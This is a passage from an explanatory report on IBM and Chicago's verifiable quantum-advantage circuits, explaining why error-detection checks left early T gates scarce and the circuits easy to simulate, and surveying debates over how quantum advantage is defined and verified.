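Qiu and colleagues argue that the ring had almost no T gates in its first half because of the checks that let IBM and Chicago guarantee the fidelity. These checks leave room for T gates mainly near the end of the circuit, where they add little to the work of a classical simulation. Making the circuit verifiable therefore limits the early T gates that would make it harder to simulate. BlueQubit's peaked circuits had a related weakness, because the cancellation that gave them a checkable answer also made them easy to simulate.

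### Where the checks leave room

A T gate leaves the checks intact only where they would miss an accidental Z. The experimenters find these places by tracing each check backwards from its final readout. Near the end of the circuit, a check involves few qubits. Further back it spreads to more, and after a few layers it acts on a typical qubit as X, Y or Z more or less at random. Several checks then usually act on the same qubit with different operators, which rules out a T gate there. Checks that detect more errors leave fewer places for T gates, and the early layers have the fewest.

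The line circuit's checks are public, so Qiu's team could count the places where they left room for T gates. In each of the first 59 layers, T gates could go in only 2.8–7.0% of the positions after controlled-Z gates. The share rose to 32% in the next ten layers and 89% in the last one. In the ring circuit, 278 of the 314 T gates are in the last ten layers, and only one is in the first 50 of the 73 layers. The ring's checks are not public, but IBM and Chicago inserted as many T gates as the checks allowed, so the layers without T gates probably had almost no room for them.

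### Why an early T gate is harder to simulate

Suppose two qubits, A and B, have three gates left in a circuit: a Hadamard on A, a controlled-NOT that flips B when A is 1, and another Hadamard on A. A T gate is a weighted sum of two operations, doing nothing and applying a Z. If a T gate acts on A before these gates, the first Hadamard turns the Z into an X, and the controlled-NOT copies the X to B. The two terms then differ on both qubits, so a program that processes A before B has to keep the terms separate until it has processed B.

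If the T gate comes after the controlled-NOT, its Z never reaches B, so the program can add the two terms as soon as it finishes with A. In a 64-qubit circuit, a Z from an early T gate can spread to every qubit, so the program may have to keep the extra bit for most of the calculation. Each extra bit doubles the size of the program's table. A T gate in the last few layers affects only nearby qubits.

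Qiu and colleagues use two measures of the difficulty. Both require cutting the circuit at some layer into an early part and a late part.

The early axis rank is the number of independent T gates in the early part of the circuit. To calculate it, the team traces the Z from each early T gate back to the start, where it becomes a string of Pauli operators, and notes which qubits the string flips. Three T gates with the flip patterns 110, 011 and 101 have a rank of two, because adding the first two patterns bit by bit gives the third.

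The early entanglement is the largest number of bits of entanglement that the early Clifford gates create between the qubits the program has covered and the rest. Together, the two measures limit the size of the table, which needs at most 2ʷ entries, where

*w* ≤ early axis rank + early entanglement + 1 + *g*

and *g* counts the late two-qubit gates that connect covered qubits to uncovered ones. For the ring, cutting after layer 52 gives 2 + 31 + 1 + 22 = 56. This is a loose limit, since Renaud's simulation needed only 36. But T gates in the late part do not appear in the formula at all, because each one makes the calculation slightly longer without enlarging the table. The early entanglement was already close to 32 bits, the maximum for 64 qubits, so early T gates had much more room to increase.

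The team tested the effect by moving some of the ring's T gates to random places in the first half, ignoring the checks. With 36 T gates there, the best *w* found in a 60-second search rose from 39 to 54. Six were enough to push *w* past the program's limit of about 40. A longer search might find smaller tables, and IBM and Chicago could not have certified these altered circuits. But the total number of T gates stayed at 314, so their position must have caused the increase.

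### Random circuits with checks

To see whether the ring was typical, Qiu's team generated 180 random ring circuits with 32, 48 or 64 qubits and added checks with IBM's public search tool. The table gives the averages for 64 qubits and 16 checks, with 20 circuits at each depth.

| Layers | Places in the first half open to T gates | Early axis rank (maximum 64) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 64 |
| 64 | 6.4% | 62 |
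| 96 | 0% | 0 |

In the shallowest circuits, the checks do not reach the first half. At 64 layers they close most of the first half, but the 130 or so places still open are enough for almost every independent flip pattern. In one such circuit, searching for checks ten times as thoroughly cut the number of open places from 511 to 77, but the rank stayed at 64. The rank collapses only when the circuit is somewhat deeper than it is wide. At one and a half times as many layers as qubits, 59 of the 60 circuits across all three sizes had no early places left open.

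The ring has 73 layers and 64 qubits, which puts it between the last two rows, but its early axis rank of 1 is much closer to the last row's. The exact settings IBM and Chicago used to choose the ring's checks are not public, so the random circuits are only similar to the ring.

The line circuit had as many layers as qubits. Even with 27 checks, its first 35 layers had 91 places open for T gates, and IBM and Chicago used nearly all of the places available before layer 60. The sideways simulation succeeded anyway, because it takes the same amount of computation wherever the T gates are. Competition between checks and T gates helps to explain why the ring was easy to simulate, but not why the line was.

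### Counterexamples to a general law

It would be tempting to conclude that more checks always make a circuit easier to simulate. Qiu and colleagues give counterexamples to each step of that argument:

- The number of checks does not determine how many places are open. Any number of checks that act only as Z leave room for T gates everywhere, while a single check that acts as X on every qubit leaves none. For the ring itself, the team found different valid sets of checks that left different numbers of places.
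- The number of open places does not determine the size of the table. Some circuits have one check and no early places for T gates, yet their tables grow without limit as the circuits get larger.
- Having many open places does not force the fidelity bound down. Some circuits can take any number of T gates without losing any guaranteed fidelity.

Other methods can easily simulate the circuits in the second example, so a large table doesn't prove that a circuit is hard to simulate. The paper's abstract attributes the ease of simulation to "verification itself", a stronger claim than these results support. The mechanism depends on the circuit's depth and on which checks the experimenters choose.

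### Why the ring can still have plenty of "magic"

Because their T gates clustered in the last layers, Martiel and colleagues tested whether the circuits had lost "magic", a measure of how far a state is from any Clifford state. They simulated 40 circuits, each with 20 qubits, 20 layers and 100 T gates. Checks restricted where the T gates could go in 20 of the circuits, and the other 20 had free placement. The restricted circuits typically had slightly less magic. Their lowest value was 17.66, while the highest value with free placement was 18.00. The team concluded that restricted placement did not meaningfully reduce magic, "ruling out such simple shortcuts to simulation".

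This finding is compatible with the argument of Qiu's team, because magic describes the final state and is a poor guide to how much work a particular simulation takes. For example, 64 qubits that never interact, each with its own T gate, have 64 times the magic of one such qubit, but a computer can simulate them one at a time. Late T gates similarly add magic while affecting few other qubits.

The two teams calculated different axis ranks for a related reason. Martiel and colleagues included all 314 T gates and got the maximum of 64, while Qiu and colleagues included only those in the first half and got 1. Both are correct, but the second is more relevant to Renaud's method. The magic result supports the narrower conclusion, in the supplement to the IBM and Chicago paper, that the circuits should still be challenging for stabilizer methods, whose running time depends mainly on the number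 of T gates.

The output strings are also a poor guide to how hard a circuit is to simulate. *Anticoncentration in Clifford Circuits and Beyond* (2025) shows that the number of T gates needed to bring a Clifford circuit's output statistics close to those of a fully random circuit grows very slowly with the size of the system. A circuit can therefore pass statistical tests of randomness and still be easy to simulate.

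### What a harder circuit would cost

The most direct remedy is to add early T gates, as IBM and Chicago did in the third circuit. That circuit has an early axis rank of 34, but it has 7 checks instead of 12, and its fidelity bound is less than half the ring's. On balance it is harder to simulate, because although a classical computer has to produce only about half as many good samples, the smallest known table is about 34 million times larger. However, the guarantee is weaker, and resolving an XEB signal would take more than four times as many samples. Qiu and colleagues caution that two circuits with different checks are not enough to define a trade-off curve.

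Designers can calculate the early axis rank and early entanglement before running a circuit, so they could choose checks that detect errors and still leave useful early places for T gates. They could also make the circuit shallower, but checks help most on deep circuits. Martiel and Javadi-Abhari achieved a 236-fold gain in fidelity on Clifford circuits with twice as many layers as qubits. Judging by the random circuits, a circuit of that shape would probably have no room for early T gates.

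Changing the connections between qubits can also block a simulation method. Closing the line into a ring blocked the sideways sweep, and it takes only one extra gate in every other layer. Manabe and colleagues note that the ring can also let the checks reach more of the circuit. This helps detect errors but may leave less room for T gates, which may have made Renaud's method easier. The line and ring differ in too many other ways to be sure.

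Some of the more complicated two-qubit gates that would block the sweep are Clifford gates, so the checks would still work. But IBM's chip might have to build each one from several controlled-Z gates. If each needed two, at the same error rate, the ring's fidelity without checks would fall from 0.0029 to about 0.000008.

Adding qubits raises the limit on entanglement. It is the main option for undoped circuits, which have no T gates to move. Qiu's team estimates that simulating these circuits becomes impractical for GPU clusters between 80 and 90 qubits. An 85-qubit line with 85 layers would need 3,570 two-qubit gates, compared with 2,415 for the 70-qubit version. At the line circuit's error rate, the extra gates would reduce the fidelity without checks from about 0.011 to 0.001. An open line would also need more than about 86 layers to escape the sideways sweep.

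The acceptance rate need not fall as quickly with circuit size as the figure of one in 6.8 million for a circuit with twice the ring's gates suggests. Errors can cancel in the checks, and Qiu and colleagues prove that with *r* checks and independent errors, at least one run in 2ʳ passes. Twelve checks therefore can't reduce the rate below one in 4,096, and a rate of one in 6.8 million would require at least 23.

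Runs that pass the checks by luck usually contain harmful errors, which lower the fidelity. Adding checks can restore it, but this lowers the acceptance rate and may leave fewer places for T gates.

Full error correction would avoid post-selection and allow T gates anywhere in the circuit. According to Quantum Frontiers, 100 good logical qubits that can run about 100,000 gates would require thousands of physical qubits, compared with the 76 used for the ring. T gates on error-corrected qubits generally need extra operations that can fail, so IBM and Chicago could no longer assume that T gates add no noise and would need a new argument for the fidelity bound.

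## Has quantum advantage arrived, and did its definition change?

Giving up T gates to make room for checks is worthwhile only if a demonstration of quantum advantage needs checks. IBM says it does, and that a result nobody can validate is not an advantage, however long a classical computer would take to reproduce it. Some commentators in August 2026 described this as a new standard, with trust replacing speed. The choice of standard affects whether advantage has arrived, because IBM's standard excludes the experiments that have best withstood classical simulation.

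### From a speed test to a condition on the output

In 2012 the physicist John Preskill used the term "quantum supremacy" for tasks "going beyond what can be achieved with ordinary digital computers", in a passage that Hangleiter quotes. The phrase does not mention verification, but theorists were already working on it. Shepherd and Bremner's 2009 test planted a secret in a circuit so that an ordinary computer could check the output. Google also set a verification goal in its 2019 paper, which was to reach an XEB score high enough to make the classical computing required "prohibitively large". But the main dispute was over the 10,000-year estimate, and IBM's rebuttal that year was about running time.

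*A Framework for Quantum Advantage*, written in June 2025 by 15 researchers at IBM and the French quantum computing company Pasqal, made validation one of two conditions. It accepts several kinds:

- Proven limits on the error, from full error correction, some forms of error mitigation, or post-selection.
- An answer that a classical computer can check efficiently, such as the factors of a number or the peak of a peaked circuit.
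- A score that ranks rival answers. For example, any trial state of a molecule has an average energy at or above the true minimum, so the lower of two exactly calculated energies is closer to it, even if nobody knows the minimum.

The other condition is a "quantum separation", meaning that the quantum computer improves on classical computation alone in efficiency, cost or accuracy. A slower but more accurate quantum computer could therefore qualify.

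Under the framework, several sampling claims, including Google's 2019 and 67-qubit experiments and Quantinuum's on H2, count as "unsubstantiated" because nobody had certified the computations. The framework describes post-selected error detection, including spacetime codes, as a promising alternative for circuits of limited size. IBM and Chicago used that method a year later, and Gambetta and Javadi-Abhari co-wrote both papers, so IBM helped write the standard that its experiment was designed to meet. The standard may still be a good one, but *Quantum kernels on breast data* (2026), a machine-learning paper that uses the framework as a checklist, rightly calls it "a proposed functional definition, not an adopted standard". It also points out that both institutions behind the framework sell quantum computing.

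Other researchers define advantage differently. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) proposes five properties of an ideal advantage. One is predictability, which requires good evidence that a quantum computer will have the advantage once the technology exists. Factoring already meets this condition, although no existing machine can do it at a useful size. Hangleiter requires a programmable machine to solve a task that was specified in advance and that no classical machine can do at the time. The gap between quantum and classical machines must also widen disproportionately as the task grows. He expects evidence that the machine solved the task, but it can be the kind that physicists accept for other experiments.

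IBM has also changed how it describes the classical methods a quantum computer must beat. A November 2025 press release, reproduced by SemiWiki (2025), defined advantage as solving a problem better than "all classical-only methods". The July 2026 release refers only to "leading classical simulation methods".

| Date | Source | What the quantum computer must beat | What the output needs |
|---|---|---|---|
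| 2012 | Preskill | Ordinary digital computers | Not stated |
| 2019 | Google | A classical computation of prohibitive cost | A high enough XEB score |
| June 2025 | *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* | Classical computation alone | Rigorous validation |
| November 2025 | SemiWiki (IBM release) | All classical-only methods | Not in the definition |
| July 2026 | IBM | Leading classical simulation methods | Trust that the results are accurate |
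| September 2026 | Hangleiter | Any classical machine at the time | Experimental evidence of correctness |

The demand for verification is therefore older than the first claims of advantage. IBM's position is stricter in that it refuses to count experiments that extrapolate their fidelity from easier circuits. This changes what IBM accepts as evidence, but the field has not adopted it. Meanwhile, the July wording sets a looser requirement for the classical comparison. Leaving out just one classical method can make a large difference to an apparent advantage, an effect that *Quantum kernels on breast data* measures.

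### How the press described the shift

The clearest statement that the definition had changed came from an advertisement, *Vom Tempo-Rekord zum Vertrauens-Beweis* ("From speed record to proof of trust"), published in August 2026 on the German financial site FinanzNachrichten. Its summary says that the definition of a proven quantum advantage "verschiebt sich" (is shifting), first with Google and then with IBM. The advertisement, which features a company called Quantum X Labs, is evidence of how companies presented the story to investors but offers little evidence of what researchers had agreed.

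Headlines also tended to overstate the guarantee. *Quantencomputer vor dem Durchbruch?* (2026), on the same site, said that IBM "löst das Vertrauensproblem" (solves the trust problem), although its summary said only that IBM had made quantum calculations easier to check. TechSpot's *Researchers claim a major quantum computing breakthrough* (2026) credited the researchers with "proving the answer was correct", but IBM and Chicago had only put a lower limit on the fidelity.

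Speed remained part of the coverage. In September, Starr reported the Nighthawk r2 experiment under a headline that compared 19 seconds with a century. The same month, *Game On* (Swayne, 2026) described a Quantinuum experiment in which the quantum advantage grows exponentially and the result can be checked efficiently. Companies were still making claims about both speed and verification, sometimes for the same experiment.

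### Verdicts before the August simulation

IBM begins its case for an "advantage era" by objecting to judging a hard circuit by easier ones, because noise may behave differently in them. In its July post on trusted computation, IBM presents the Chicago, Qedma and Algorithmiq studies as three ways to build trust in a result without a classical answer to check it against. Gambetta made the same point in Ars Technica's *Quantum computers outperform classical ones, with results you can trust* (2026): "Trusted computing when you can't do classical simulations is a big deal."

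IBM concedes in its post that announcing an advantage "does not close the case". The framework goes further and recommends caution until the best classical methods have had "adequate opportunity" to challenge a claim. Gambetta declared the new era three weeks after the line circuit appeared on the tracker. Manabe and colleagues' August simulation suggests that he did so too soon, at least for the doped Clifford result.

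Outside reactions in July were more cautious. Marin Ivezic, the consultant who wrote PostQuantum's analysis, considered the progress on verification real but called the "era" "a claim awaiting community adjudication". He also reported comments two researchers made to *IEEE Spectrum*. Hangleiter said the Qedma and Algorithmiq papers essentially say that their results seem hard to simulate, which he thought appropriate. Jens Eisert, of the Free University of Berlin, described establishing quantum advantage as a continuing process of building confidence, with no single threshold.

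Eisert's view fits what happened next better than a yes-or-no verdict does. The classical simulations lowered confidence that the line and ring circuits were hard to simulate, but raised confidence in their fidelity. Confidence in hardness does not automatically carry over to a new circuit. Each time IBM and Chicago replaced a circuit, classical researchers had to start testing again, so the third circuit did not start with a long record of failed attempts to simulate it.

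### The argument that advantage arrived earlier

Hangleiter's essay, first posted in March 2026 and revised on 9 September, argues that quantum advantage has been achieved, mainly by the random circuit sampling experiments of Google, the University of Science and Technology of China and Quantinuum. He praises IBM and Chicago's method of estimating fidelity but says that their experiment's practical advantage "remains outstanding". His revision came after the simulation of the line but before the ring simulations of September and November, which strengthen that reservation.

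Hangleiter informally asked theorists and experimenters in his field whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage yet, and fewer than half said yes. He gives no sample size, so this is only a rough indication. He had expected overwhelming agreement. He thinks part of the reason is that people heard classical computers had matched Google's 2019 experiment but didn't follow the larger experiments.

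Hangleiter's argument depends on defining the task carefully. If the task is to produce strings with the frequencies that some state of a given fidelity would give, coin flips can do it. Take the ideal state of a random circuit and make all its amplitudes the same size while keeping their phases. The new state has a fidelity of about π/4, or 0.79, with the ideal one, yet measuring it in the usual way gives completely random strings. Hangleiter says AI models alerted him to this flaw in his original definition.

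Hangleiter therefore requires the sampler to commit to one state and be able to measure it in any Pauli basis specified afterwards. Most of the experiments measured each circuit in only one basis, so applying this definition to them assumes that they could have used another basis and got samples of the same quality. He considers that reasonable because changing the basis takes only one-qubit gates, which are much more accurate than two-qubit gates, and because the teams found no sign of noise that depended on later gates. IBM and Chicago's bound fits this definition well because it concerns the fidelity of the state as well as the strings it yields.

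The next step is to establish the fidelity. Hangleiter acknowledges that the largest experiments used "a proxy of a proxy", a phrase IBM uses as a criticism. But he finds the estimates convincing because several methods, starting from smaller or simplified circuits, give consistent answers. They could all be wrong only if something changed just as the experimenters moved to the hard circuit. He compares this evidence with that for the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, which also required noise models and extensive data processing.

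A more suspicious reader might consider only the XEB score, not the quantum state. Efficient classical programs can also achieve XEB scores by cutting a circuit into parts. Scores fall exponentially with depth, and Hangleiter puts the rate at 0.4–0.5 per layer for the best such programs on circuits like Google's, compared with 0.2–0.4 for the experiments. At rates of 0.45 and 0.3, for example, the program's score after 20 layers would be roughly 0.0001 and the experiment's 0.0025. Better programs could close this gap, so he considers an advantage on the XEB task plausible but unsettled.

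Hangleiter thinks the strongest objection is that the best theoretical evidence for hardness applies to nearly perfect sampling, whereas the superconducting processors achieved fidelities of around 0.1%. He replies that even 0.1% is far higher than the fidelity of random noise, and that years of effort have produced no efficient classical algorithm for the task. His reply still relies on failed attempts, and similar arguments for IBM's circuits lasted only weeks. But Google's 67-qubit circuit has withstood classical attempts since 2023, and it lacks the regular line structure and late T gates that helped classical methods with IBM's circuits. That makes its hardness more credible, though still unproven.

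Hangleiter compares quantum advantage today with Bell tests in the 1980s. Those experiments showed that measurements on separated particles are correlated in ways that no theory of local, pre-existing properties allows. The early tests had loopholes, but most physicists accepted the basic result before later experiments closed them. He says the open loopholes for quantum advantage are scalability and verifiability. The comparison is limited because physicists can easily calculate the quantum predictions for a Bell test, but nobody has calculated the ideal probabilities for the largest sampling experiments.

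IBM and Hangleiter reach different verdicts partly because they accept different evidence. The sampling experiments he relies on do not count under the 2025 framework. By his criteria, IBM's flagship experiment had not shown a practical advantage as of September. No named researcher appears to have published a comparable overall verdict between the November simulation and early December 2026.

### How the Quantum Advantage Tracker works

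The framework had called for public leaderboards on which people could challenge claims. IBM, Algorithmiq, BlueQubit and researchers at the Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, helped launch the Quantum Advantage Tracker in November 2025. It began with three categories that broadly follow the framework:

- *Observable estimation* covers expectation values, such as the magnetization of a material.
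- *Variational problems* cover tasks such as finding the lowest energy of a molecule, where researchers can rank rival answers.
- *Classically verifiable problems* cover tasks whose answers an ordinary computer can check.

As of May 2026, the Quantum Advantage Tracker required contributors to its classically verifiable category to score their solutions against known answers or "efficiently checkable witnesses", meaning data that let a classical computer confirm an answer quickly. Contributors could use the problems provided or specify their own circuits. Each entry listed the method, result, running time, computing resources and institution, with separate times for the quantum and classical parts.

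Inclusion in the tracker is not an endorsement. According to PostQuantum, the tracker treats the July results as active candidates that need further benchmarking. The tracker's own invitation to help expand "the list of verified candidates" is less clear. Readers could easily think this means someone has verified the advantage, when a contributor may have verified only that an answer is correct.

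Algorithmiq's *Quantum computers model complexity of materials in significant step towards quantum advantage* (2025) describes the tracker as "overseen by the academic community". In its article on the tracker, IBM says that it received 30 submissions within a few months of its launch, and that people from Caltech, Los Alamos National Laboratory and other institutions have contributed submissions and reviews. But three of the four founding groups are companies with their own advantage candidates, and Flatiron theorists supported Algorithmiq's work.

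IBM sponsors the tracker and has its own claims listed on it. Weak claims have still been exposed there. IBM's researchers posted a classical solution to a peaked circuit that beat IBM's own quantum processor, and outsiders posted the first probabilities for the ring. The conflict of interest matters more when someone has to decide whether a candidate has succeeded. In July, IBM announced that its own experiment had succeeded, while the tracker still listed it as a candidate.

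Under the framework, researchers should also publish enough methods and data for others to reproduce a result. IBM and Chicago did so for the ring circuit and its samples but not for its checks, so outsiders have been able to test the claim of hardness more thoroughly than the calculation behind the fidelity bound.

### IBM's forecast for the end of 2026

In the November 2025 release reproduced by SemiWiki, IBM said it expected the wider community to confirm the first cases of verified quantum advantage by the end of 2026. Algorithmiq's chief executive, Sabrina Maniscalco, was more cautious in the same release, saying "quantum advantage will take time to verify". IBM did not say who would speak for the community or how much agreement would count as confirmation.

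By early December 2026, no candidate on the tracker appears to have received that confirmation. Classical methods have caught up with BlueQubit's peaked circuits and with the undoped, line and ring circuits, and the third doped circuit is still too new to judge. No one has successfully challenged the Qedma and Algorithmiq results, but that is weaker than confirmation.

BlueQubit's Nighthawk r2 experiment doesn't show that the forecast was right either, because its fidelity estimate is the kind of indirect evidence that IBM criticizes. IBM's objection also applies to Hangleiter's case for Google's experiments, and his poll suggests that the wider community was far from agreeing on them.

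The forecast is therefore unmet so far, with less than four weeks left. The 2025 framework predicted only that "credible evidence" of advantage would probably emerge within two years, a deadline that falls in June 2027. Credible evidence is a lower standard than community confirmation, and the Qedma and Algorithmiq results could arguably meet it if they continue to withstand classical challenges.

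### What "useful" would add

The introduction to *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* describes the goal as an advantage in "practical, real-world computational tasks". The paper's two formal conditions leave out the word "practical", so a certified list of random strings could meet them. This helps explain why people can agree on the facts of an experiment and still disagree about its importance.

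Hangleiter calls random circuit sampling "a (nearly) useless" task, and doped Clifford sampling has no practical application either. Certified randomness is a possible use for related experiments, but IBM and Chicago did not produce their strings for that purpose. The experiments are still worthwhile as tests of the hardware and of whether quantum mechanics continues to describe large, complicated systems correctly.

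The two partner studies come closer to practical use because they address questions in physics. But PostQuantum notes that neither demonstrates a complete working application or a commercially useful speedup over the best classical approach. *IBM Quantum advantage, Claude cracks HAWK PQC, AT&T and D-Wave, ZuriQ, Multiverse*, from the newsletter Quantum Pirates, also stresses that IBM is not claiming to optimize supply chains or discover profitable drugs.

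Some statements blur these distinctions. The summary of Live Science's July report says that all three experiments involved "useful computations", which is wrong for the sampling experiment. IBM's May 2026 update to *The dawn of quantum advantage* (2025) says that partners including Q-CTRL, Qedma and Algorithmiq are proving that "useful quantum is here, now", and mentions shorter running times and more trustworthy heuristics. These could be valuable, but each would need its own comparison with the best classical method, and the doped Clifford result provides no evidence for them.

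Requiring a useful result would make it harder for a quantum computer to beat classical methods. In a sampling contest, a classical computer has to imitate the circuit. A company trying to design a material or schedule deliveries only needs a good enough answer, so it can use approximations, laboratory data or an entirely different method. The comparison should also count all the work the quantum approach requires, including discarded runs and classical processing. For machine learning on ordinary tables, loading the data is another obstacle. *Quantum kernels on breast data* notes that loading *N* records takes time proportional to *N* whatever the circuit, so the only advantage left to look for was in accuracy.

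Breaking today's encryption would have practical consequences, but it is still far off. PostQuantum cites a 2025 estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 1,400 logical qubits, built from close to a million physical ones.
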